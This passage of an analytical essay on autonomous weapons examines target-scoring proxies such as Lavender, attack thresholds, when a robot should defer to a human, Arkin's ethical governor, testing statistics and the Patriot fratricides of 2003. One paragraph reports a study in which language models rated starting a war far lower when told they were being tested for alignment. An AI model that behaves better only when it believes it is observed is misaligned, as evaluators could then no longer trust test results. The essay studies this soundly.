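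The naval engineer J. S. Canning has suggested a general version of this policy, in which machines target only other machines and humans make any decision to target people. Sharkey replies that a machine usually cannot hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and he imagines a robot killing a little girl because she points her ice cream at it. His objection is strong against robots that look for rifles but weak against missile defense.

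A restriction can also make a task look simpler than it is. Lin and colleagues describe a robotic sentry for the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. Anyone who enters the zone is presumed to be an enemy, so the robot only has to detect people, not separate friend from foe. People have already made that judgment, and the robot's results are only as accurate as their presumption. The robot would also treat a defector or a lost farmer as an enemy.

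Heller suggests that an exceptionally valuable target, such as Osama bin Laden, would also simplify the assessment, because only massive civilian harm would be excessive. This holds only if the robot has found the right person. Sharkey cites the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of a CIA drone strike in Afghanistan in which the operators mistook a man for bin Laden. The strike killed three people, reportedly local men collecting scrap metal.

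Programmed features work best in restricted missions, such as those against missiles or submarines, where a teleoperator would also have the least to interpret. A robot's success in these missions is therefore poor evidence that it could judge the risk from a car at a checkpoint.

### Lavender and the scoring of suspicion

When a system has to find fighters who live among civilians, its designers may use proxies, which are observable facts statistically associated with being a fighter. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used to select people in Gaza for attack. People approved and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but a robot that searched for individual militants would need to make the same kind of inference.

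The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender* that the system of that name had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. His investigation, published by +972 Magazine (2024), was based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this. In a written response to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify each target, and each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes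 that the IDF doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but judges that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

The reported features come from a 2021 book on human-machine teams, which Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Biggar's *Meta and Lavender* quotes the investigation's summary of the book, in which the "hundreds and thousands" of features that could raise a person's rating include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing cell phones. These examples illustrate the method but don't prove that Lavender used those features.

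An example with invented numbers shows why such features are weak evidence. Suppose that 3 percent of adults are militants, and that 60 percent of militants and 10 percent of everyone else often change phones. Among 100,000 adults, 1,800 militants and 9,700 other people would have this feature, so about 84 percent of the people with it would not be militants. Combining several features can help, but only if each adds new evidence. A family that has fled its bombed home may change its phones, address and chat groups at the same time. A program that treated these changes as three independent signs of militancy would overstate the evidence, because all three have the same cause.

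The choice of training examples can introduce another error. Fortune reports that Lavender's training data included civil defense workers, who do rescue and emergency work. If designers label these workers as militants, the software will learn to treat their behavior as suspicious. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because testers who use the same loose definition of a militant will count a flagged rescue worker as a correct result.

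According to the sources, whose account Ynetnews relays, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the system was 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved its extensive use. If 90 percent of the people it marked were militants, about 1,000 out of every 10,000 were not. The test could estimate how many people were wrongly marked, but someone would have to examine each case to identify them.

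By the officers' account, this often didn't happen. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the investigation's finding that early in the war, officers did not have to check why the machine had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One source typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. The drone crew in Uruzgan reasoned similarly when they came to treat "military-age male" as implying hostility.

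If these accounts are right, they show how a proxy can come to be treated as proof of guilt. Sharing a chat group with a militant may be a reason to investigate someone. But once the software has combined that fact with many others into a score, an officer who sees only the score can't tell whether it reflects an intercepted order to attack or a neighborhood group chat. If the officer approves the strike without investigating, the proxy has replaced the investigation it was supposed to prompt. An autonomous robot using the same score would attack without that investigation too, unless its designers had programmed it to stop and ask a human.

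## Setting the rule for acting, holding back or asking a human

Premise 4 is that programmers can write a decision rule over the features. This is true in the sense that the simplest such rule takes a single line of arithmetic. But the rule needs numbers that no sensor can measure. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to attack a harmless person than to let an attacker go.

### The probability that justifies an attack

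Suppose a robot guarding a checkpoint estimates a probability p that an approaching car is a real threat. Let F be the loss from a wrongful attack and M the loss from a missed threat, and assume a correct decision has zero loss.

| Choice | If the car is a threat | If the car is harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | F | (1 − p) × F |
| Hold fire | M | 0 | p × M |

Attacking is the less bad choice when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM. Rearranging this gives the rule that the robot should attack only if

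p > F / (F + M)

With F = 9 and M = 1, killing a harmless driver counts as nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, and the threshold is 0.90. Raising F to 20 raises the threshold to about 0.95. At an estimate of 0.92, a robot would therefore attack in the first case and hold back in the second. Two robots with identical sensors and software could make the same estimate and still act differently because their designers disagreed about the value of a life, which better sensors wouldn't resolve.

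The formula also makes Arkin's point about self-protection more precise. If the car could destroy only the robot, M might be 0.1 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 0.99, so at 0.92 the robot should hold fire. If M is low enough, the robot may not need to kill at all. The same calculation applies to a teleoperated robot, because its operator is just as safe. The higher threshold doesn't apply when the robot is protecting other people, as the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul were trying to do, because M is then high even if the operators are in no danger.

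Harm to bystanders raises the threshold for attacking. Suppose an attack would do them an amount of harm C whether or not the car is hostile. The threshold becomes (F + C) / (F + M). If F is 9 and M is 1, a C of 0.5 raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. If C exceeds M, the threshold is above 1, so even certainty that the car is hostile would not justify the attack.

The rule also relies on good calibration near the threshold. Suppose only 80 percent of the cars that a robot gives a 0.92 probability of being hostile are in fact hostile. Under the rule, the robot would attack every such car, even though attacking has an expected loss of 1.8 and holding fire only 0.8.

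### When asking a human is worth the delay

A robot that is unsure can ask its operator. This takes time, during which the threat may come closer, and the operator may get the answer wrong. Call the cost of the delay D, and suppose the operator errs with probability e whether or not the car is hostile. Then

Expected loss from asking = D + e × [pM + (1 − p)F]

With p = 0.92, F = 9, M = 1 and D = 0.2, the choices compare as follows.

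| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 0.08 × 9 | 0.72 |
| Hold fire | 0.92 × 1 | 0.92 |
| Ask an operator who errs 10% of the time | 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.64 | 0.364 |
| Ask an operator who errs 40% of the time | 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.64 | 0.856 |

Asking the better operator halves the loss, but asking the worse one leads to a greater loss than attacking at once. The break-even error rate is about 32 percent. Whether to keep the human therefore depends partly on how often operators actually err, which can't be determined from investigations of past strikes.

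The kind of error the operator makes also matters. An operator who approves every request never misses an attacker, but also never stops a wrongful attack. The expected loss is then 0.72 from wrongful attacks plus 0.2 from the delay, or 0.92, which is higher than the expected loss with no operator.

With the better operator, the robot should hold fire when its estimate is below about 0.61, ask between 0.61 and 0.96, and attack above 0.96. With the worse operator, asking is never the best choice. Asking also stops being worthwhile if the delay does as much harm as a missed threat, which is roughly true for a ship with a missile seconds away.

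In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, MacIntosh (2014) argues that asking a human can have other drawbacks. A weapon that its operators can recall needs a radio link, which an enemy might hack. A person may also judge best when planning an attack, before the confusion of battle and the temptation to flinch. If the planner foresaw that compassion would make it hard to go through with the attack, MacIntosh thinks that feeling it later is no reason to call the attack off, but that discovering many more people will die than expected is a good reason.

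That concession covers a lot of real cases. The child in the Kabul footage and the vehicles' turn away from the troops in Uruzgan were both late information that should have reopened the decision. MacIntosh could answer that a robot might notice such changes itself, since he thinks getting the final call right matters more than who or what makes it. But the robot would then have to recognize which new facts should reopen the decision, which is the frame problem again.

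### Letting the machine decide the clear cases

The best evidence on when to ask a human comes from outside the military. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They calibrated the model's estimates by sorting its raw scores into bins and counting how many statements in each bin were true. They then showed the calibrated estimates to 1,501 participants and recorded how often they were right at each level of the estimate.

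When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, people were right 62 percent of the time, which is better than chance. When its estimate was below 33 or above 69 percent, they would have done better by following it. This suggests that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea on a new group of participants.

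| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to one or the other. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50 percent contains little information.

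The fact-checkers mainly went wrong by trusting themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected statistically for this overconfidence, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting for distrust of the AI added only 0.1. The fact-checkers gave good advice too little weight, while participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulated drone mission gave up correct answers because a robot disagreed, even though its advice was random. In an earlier study, by contrast with the fact-checkers, professional radiologists judged their own ability well but distrusted the AI. Drone operators may not resemble any of these groups.

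The case for asking weakened as the AI improved. In August 2026 the economists repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had internet access and was right 86.4 percent of the time. They predicted that the best policy would send people only 13.9 percent of the statements, down from 45.5 percent, and would be hardly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They based this on the earlier data, not a new experiment with people, but the method had predicted the accuracy of the policies in the table to within two percentage points.

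An armed robot would need very different cut-offs. The study treated calling a true statement false and calling a false one true as equally bad, which amounts to setting F equal to M. At the upper cut-off of 69 percent, nearly a third of the statements the AI accepted would be false. A commander who thought a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a miss would need a different cut-off for firing. At the checkpoint, unlike in the experiment, drivers may also be trying to fool the machine, and nobody has an answer key.

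Participants erred on 38 percent of the most uncertain statements, compared with 26.5 percent overall. The same problem would arise with a robot that asks only when it is unsure, because it would send its operator the hardest cases. An army that tested its operators on ordinary cases would therefore overestimate how much they help. In the checkpoint example, raising the operator's error rate from 26.5 to 38 percent would make asking worse than attacking at once.

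*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) looks for a way to automate as much as possible while keeping the error rate among the machine's released answers under a set limit. Experts evaluate some of the machine's output to establish where that limit lies, and the paper proves that some minimum of this human effort is unavoidable. For a robot the minimum could be large. To be fairly sure that a group of cars rated at 0.92 is not really at the threshold of 0.90, testers would need to learn afterwards what the drivers of about 700 such cars had intended. They could arrange this with actors in peacetime exercises, but usually not in war.

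### How much difference the human makes

If the machine is much better at telling threats from harmless cases, a sensible operator will nearly always agree with it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the operator then contributes. They use entropy, which in information theory measures uncertainty:

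Human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is whether the system attacks and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The measure is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, since nothing then remains uncertain, and 1 if the operator's choices have no connection with the machine's.

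Suppose the machine marks half of all vehicles as targets. If the operator overrules one in ten of its decisions, at the same rate for vehicles it marked and vehicles it didn't, the measure is 47 percent. If the operator overrules only one in a hundred, the measure falls to 8 percent, even though the operator makes the final decision on every attack.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself while a human decides whether to engage. They compared the machine's and the human's sensitivity, a standard measure of how well each separates targets from other objects. Human responsibility fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as sensitive. Responsibility was 40 to 60 percent when both were equally good and 60 to 80 percent when both were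 equally poor.

In the model, keeping a human in the loop can score the same as keeping one on the loop. The operator combines the same information and reaches the same decision in both cases, and only the way to carry it out differs, by pressing a button or by doing nothing. But the model ignores time, which is the main practical difference between the two. An operator who has four seconds to stop an attack may not manage to decide at all, and the default then determines what happens.

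The numerical results assume an idealized human who knows exactly how good the machine is, weighs its advice correctly, and has independent information. A real operator with automation bias would contribute less than the model predicts, and an overconfident operator would contribute more. The main illustration also makes the surprising assumption that a wrongful attack is two-thirds as bad as a missed target. Under the threshold formula, this means attacking whenever the probability that the target is legitimate exceeds 40 percent. Douer and Meyer report that their conclusions hold for other values, as long as the human and the machine's designers use the same ones.

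The human's share of responsibility rises when the operator's values differ from those built into the machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large enough difference raised that share from below 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, because the operator no longer wanted what the machine recommended. An operator who cares more about civilians than the designers did would overrule even a very accurate machine fairly often, and would be right to do so by their own standards.

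Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. The model supports this, but a low responsibility score doesn't mean the operator is useless. The score measures how often people change what the system does, not whether the changes are improvements. An operator who decided every case by flipping a coin would score 100 percent, while one who intervened once in a thousand attacks, to save a bus full of civilians, would score close to zero. Expected loss is the better guide to whether the operator is worth having. The responsibility score is more useful for detecting when an army is about to blame an operator for decisions the machine effectively made.

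### Whether a machine knows when to ask

A rule that sends uncertain cases to a human works only if the machine can detect its own uncertainty. General AI models sometimes guess instead of declining to answer when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a set of factual questions to measure how often this happens, which it calls the "hallucination rate".

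Suppose a model answers 67 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on half of the others and leaves the rest unanswered. About one in five of its answers will be false. If it were deciding on attacks, that error rate would be twice the 10% that a threshold of 0.90 allows for even the least certain attack.

A more accurate model does not necessarily guess less often. In results that Artificial Analysis published after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 67 percent, but the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost everything it is unsure of. A robot that did the same would ask its operator constantly, so in practice it would be teleoperated.

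These tests cover facts, not camera scenes, and their scoring may encourage guessing. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses one, and declining scores zero, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. A developer who wanted it to answer only when more than 90 percent sure would have to deduct nine points for each wrong answer. The guessing rates therefore partly reflect what developers have rewarded, which they could change.

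Engineers can also take the model's probability, correct it against past outcomes as Agarwal and colleagues did, and program a fixed threshold for asking a human, instead of letting the model decide when to ask. This has become harder in one way, because the probabilities behind a reasoning model's choice of words are no longer readily available. The economists had to ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a number, and its answers often seemed rounded. A threshold of 96 percent is hard to use with a model that gives "95 percent" for everything between 91 and 98 percent.

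### Arkin's ethical governor

Setting a threshold means weighing one harm against another. The laws of war also contain flat prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking a civilian hospital, and a programmer may want to enforce these separately. The ethical governor, which Arkin's team developed for lethal unmanned systems, does this by filtering attacks between the software that proposes them and the weapon that would carry them out. It is named after the mechanical governor that kept steam engines within safe limits.

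The filter works in five steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
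4. It checks whether an order positively requires the attack. If none does, the robot holds fire even though the attack is permitted.
5. It looks for the way of carrying out the attack that would harm the fewest civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for the target's military importance.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan. The design also requires a minimum level of certainty about what the target is. People set this level before each mission, and F and M would inform their choice. If the robot isn't certain enough, it may be able to gather more evidence, an option that the simple threshold leaves out.

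Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation of a drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Its control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack the convoy that would spare both buildings, and it allowed the attack even though people in the taxi might die.

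The demonstrations show that the governor can apply its rules consistently and explain a refusal. They don't show that a robot could identify what it was looking at, because in both scenarios the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research. In the funeral scenario, if the drone had mistaken ordinary mourners for soldiers and met them on a road outside the cemetery, the rule about cultural property would not have protected them. Similarly, the governor could have approved the attack on Zemari Ahmadi's car, since the strike cell had identified it as hostile and had not noticed the children.

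A filter still has an advantage over a learned rule, because it can only remove attacks from those the control software proposes. A faulty prohibition may stop a justified attack, but it can't start an attack. The same filter could also check a human operator's commands, so this advantage supports adding such software to armed robots but doesn't justify removing the operator.

If a soldier overrode the machine, Arkin's design would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. It is not clear what came of the work. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback" from the Defense Department.

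### Proportionality as a programming problem

The governor's last step is the hardest to defend, because it is open to the objection that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Deaths can be counted, but nobody can say how many equal a bridge or a day's delay to an enemy advance. The threshold formula has the same weakness, because it puts F and M on one scale with no stated basis for that scale.

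Arkin's prototype uses a table, so it doesn't need a common unit for military necessity and collateral damage. The table has five levels of necessity and four of collateral damage, and each combination is either permitted or forbidden. At the lowest level of necessity the robot may cause no collateral damage, at the next level only low damage, and at the highest level even high damage. The entries were hypothetical, but the method is sound within limits. A person can decide whether each combination is acceptable without stating how many lives a target such as a bridge is worth.

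The usual reply to the objection is that commanders already do this. MacIntosh describes military and legal institutions as layered, with lower ranks carrying out higher ranks' decisions "as if automatically". A private doesn't work out what a hill is worth before attacking it, and on this view a robot needn't either. US practice in collateral damage estimation partly supports him, since any attack expected to kill more than a set number of people goes to a more senior commander. A robot could follow such a limit and ask a human when an attack exceeds it.

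This reply shows that a robot can apply a proportionality judgment, but the commander still makes that judgment, and it can go out of date. Suppose a commander rates a bridge at the highest level in the morning because enemy tanks are about to cross it. By the afternoon they have crossed, and destroying the bridge would achieve little. A robot with no link to headquarters would still accept as much civilian harm as it did in the morning. An officer on the spot might see the tanks on the far bank and realize that the attack was now pointless.

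Lawyers can read written limits and object to them before anybody dies, which is impossible with an officer's intuition. But a limit that is too generous does more damage than one officer's poor judgment, because every robot that uses the table will follow it. The approach is most convincing in extreme cases. Killing fifty civilians to destroy one truck is clearly excessive, even without a common unit for weighing the deaths against the military gain. In disputed cases, a table only appears to give an answer, so a cautious designer would have the robot ask a human.

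### Copying a trusted person's judgment

If people can't agree on how bad each outcome would be, programmers could try to reproduce the decisions of someone they trust. DARPA's In the Moment program explores this approach. According to *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts*, from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, the program concerns difficult decisions with "no agreed-upon right answer". Two experienced commanders could choose differently in the same situation without either being wrong.

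The program began with medical triage, in which a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to have human and algorithmic decision-makers work through the same scenarios. One of the algorithms would have information about the attributes that guide a human's decisions. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the program manager, Turek, explains that a numerical alignment score would measure how closely an algorithm matches a trusted person on such attributes. He defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

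Kitware, a software company that took part, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its system matched human decision-makers on several attributes better than baseline models did and received higher trust ratings. This is a contractor's account of its own work. DARPA had planned to follow small-unit triage with mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the second phase as an extension to cybersecurity. Neither triage nor cybersecurity involves deciding whether to kill someone, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would, or should, delegate that decision.

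The alignment score is a sensible answer to part of the problem with premise 4. It lets programmers build a rule without stating F and M, because both are implicit in the choices of the person they copy. But a high score shows only that the robot chooses like that person, whose judgment may be poor. The drone pilot in Uruzgan and the officer who investigated the strike disagreed about which call was the conservative one. A robot could align closely with either man, so somebody would still have to choose which one it should copy.

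## Testing whether the machine is the better judge

Only a direct comparison can establish premise 5, but no public test appears to have given a teleoperator and an autonomous robot the same realistic decisions about whether to attack. Some supporters of autonomous weapons want such a comparison. Wetzel (2022), in *‘Killer robots’ are coming. Is the US ready for the consequences?*, asks for thorough testing and says the weapons should, as a baseline, pose "less risk of error than a human operator".

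### What a fair comparison requires

Testers would need many scenarios with known outcomes, such as a staged checkpoint where actors play the drivers and follow a script. Each judge would face the same scenarios under the time limits of real operations. Testers would compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What to record besides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperator | A person watching the video | The person's estimate, before any software offers its own |
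| Machine | The robot | Which cases it refers to a human |
| Machine with human approval | The robot proposes and a person accepts or refuses | How many wrongful and how many justified attacks the person stops |
| Machine advising a human | A person who has seen the robot's estimate | How often the advice corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one |

Testers should count wrongful attacks, missed threats and referrals separately. A robot that never fires makes no wrongful attacks, and one that refers every hard case will look very accurate on the rest. Suppose an operator decides 1,000 cases and makes 35 mistakes, while a robot decides 850, refers 150 and makes 20 mistakes. The robot seems better. But if 25 of the operator's mistakes were among the 150 cases that the robot passed on, the operator made only 10 mistakes on the cases that the robot decided. (If both judges state probabilities,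 testers can also compare their Brier scores.)

Equal information is harder to arrange. If the robot has a thermal camera and the teleoperator gets only grainy video, a win for the robot may show only that it has better sensors. Testers could compare judgment by giving the operator the same data, or compare whole systems by giving each side the data it would have in the field. In the second test, the robot might win because of an advantage that a better video link would remove.

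The time limit can also determine the winner. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that teams of a person and a computer played better chess at the time than either alone, but that with only 30 to 60 seconds to think, the person added nothing and could even introduce errors. A test with a four-second limit would similarly favor the robot, and would be fair only for missions that allow only four seconds.

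The US Air Force has come fairly close to a direct comparison, although for planning missions rather than deciding whether to attack. In an experiment called DASH-3, people and software drew up candidate plans. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable, while the software took less than a minute and the best machine solutions were 97 percent viable. These figures compare the best software with typical people. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one of the AI tools made fewer errors than the human planners, which doesn't show how the others did.

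According to the U.S. Department of War, the software in the earlier DASH-2 was about as accurate as people. One change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. But engineers who make a change after seeing the results need to test it on new problems, and DASH-2 had only about 20 problems. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of the plans would not have worked.

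### How many trials it takes

If a robot's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

n ≈ 3 / p

If a robot makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless people therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 trials if it makes one error.

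Wetzel suggests a certainty of 99 percent or more as the threshold for a justified strike. About 300 clean trials would show an error rate below 1 percent. Showing that the robot is better than a good operator takes far more, because both make few mistakes. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

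The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With error rates of 1 and 2 percent, each arm needs about 2,300 trials. If each trial lasted as long as the surveillance before the Kabul strike, the operators would spend more than 18,000 hours watching video.

Testing the robot and the operator on the same scenarios can reduce this number if they tend to fail the same ones. If the operator also failed every scenario that the robot failed, about 800 scenarios would be enough. If their errors were unrelated, using the same scenarios would barely reduce the number needed.

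These numbers refer only to cases in which the error is possible, meaning harmless drivers for wrongful attacks and attackers for missed threats. If 5 percent of drivers are hostile, a test needs 60,000 cases to include 3,000 attackers. Testers can use a higher share of attackers than operators meet in reality, but someone who sees a bomber in every second car will probably become more suspicious than someone who sees one a year.

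The trials also have to be independent. Running one scenario 3,000 times shows how consistent a robot is but gives little evidence of how it would perform in other situations.

### Why a good test result may not hold in war

The 3/n rule applies only to situations like those in the trials. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was built and tested and those in which it is used. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

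People sometimes cope better with such surprises. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. Scharre argues that a machine would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. That fairly describes the software of the time, but a current AI model might well flag five missiles as implausible for a first strike. People also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In 2009 the airspeed indicators of an Air France jet froze. The plane was still flying normally, but its pilots misread the situation and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board.

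Newer systems add another difficulty because they can change after the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It focuses on AI agents, which choose their own tools and sources and keep memories from one task to the next. An agent that has accumulated memories is no longer quite the system that passed the test, even if nobody has updated it. The paper concludes that current methods can't support broad claims about such a system's behavior. As methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as how the system behaves on a mission with tight limits or how much its behavior varies between runs. The paper also recommends deciding in advance when test evidence expires.

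A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values of five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the runs, the prompt began with an added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models when the sentence was absent, whereas the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 models when it was present.

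Chupilkin doesn't take this as proof of deception, and few real testers would announce a test's purpose so bluntly. Human operators also know when they are in an exercise where nobody will die. The machine and the operators may therefore both behave unusually well in a test, but not necessarily to the same degree.

Poor test results may predict performance in war more reliably than good ones. If a robot mistakes actors carrying shovels for riflemen on a clear day at a training ground, nobody should expect it to do better in battlefield smoke.

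### An enemy who looks for the weak spot

An average error rate describes situations that arise by chance, but an enemy can choose the situation. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary scenes would trigger a flaw in a robot, there is a 74 percent chance that the flaw won't appear in 3,000 random trials. An enemy who discovers the trigger can reproduce it every day. Evaluators therefore need to supplement random trials with tests in which a skilled opponent tries to make the robot fail, and the same opponent should try to fool the teleoperator.

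Scharre thinks people have some natural resistance to deception because they can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own base. Machines may lack this resistance. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 136 tactical scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and rated their plans from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40 percent of it removed, and 0.48 with 40 percent replaced by conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Given conflicting reports, the models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction.

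This is good evidence that missing information and false information need separate tests. The comparison was between models, so it doesn't show that people do better. The drone crew in Uruzgan also chose one version of events and ignored the screeners' doubts.

### When every copy fails together

Two forces can have the same average error rate and very different risks of disaster. Suppose 100 operators each misjudge 1 percent of cases, independently. When they all face a decision at the same time, one of them gets it wrong on average, and more than five do so only about once in 1,900 occasions. If 100 identical robots instead make errors only because of one shared flaw, which 1 percent of situations trigger, they also average one error per occasion. But on 99 occasions out of 100 none of them fails, and on the other all 100 do.

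A test that reports only the average can't distinguish these forces. Testers also can't solve the sample-size problem by running 100 copies of a robot through the same scenario, because that amounts to one trial if the copies share their flaws. Some flaws will remain in any large program. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code after rigorous testing. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless.

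Real operators aren't fully independent, because they share training, intelligence and assumptions. An army that teaches all its crews to be suspicious of "military-age males" gives them all the same flaw. But making thousands of people commit exactly the same error at the same moment is much harder than making thousands of identical robots do so. However, engineers who find a fault in a robot can correct every copy, while retraining thousands of people takes longer and works less uniformly.

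### The Patriot losses of 2003

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On March 24 a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly also failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, and the operator accepted the machine's identification and approved the shot. Both of the Tornado's crew members died. An Army investigation later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

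After that, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On April 2 a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would now fire by itself. A Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that plane.

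The Patriots' error rate depends on the denominator. Two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were attacks on friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate per flight was about 1 in 20,000. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body that Scharre quotes, pointed out that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system that makes so many classifications can get nearly all of them right and still have an unacceptable record. A test of 3,000 trials would probably have missed a fault that rare.

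The exercises did give some warning, however. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft, and the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises. The Army had not acted on these results, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that the system had not been fixed.

The losses are evidence against relying on human approval to catch errors, since the first operator approved the machine's mistake. Scharre defends human involvement because people, though they did not prevent the first error, noticed it and intervened before it could recur across 60 batteries. Further losses were a real danger, since a day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked onto the plane. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Nobody can know how many it would have hit, and the change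 to standby did not prevent the second loss. But there is a good case for keeping someone who can stop the whole force, even if that person adds little to each decision.

A comparison should therefore also record how much damage each arrangement does between its first error and when somebody stops it. Scharre contrasts two weapons that seek out radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a known or likely target, whereas the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same sensor and software fault, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target.

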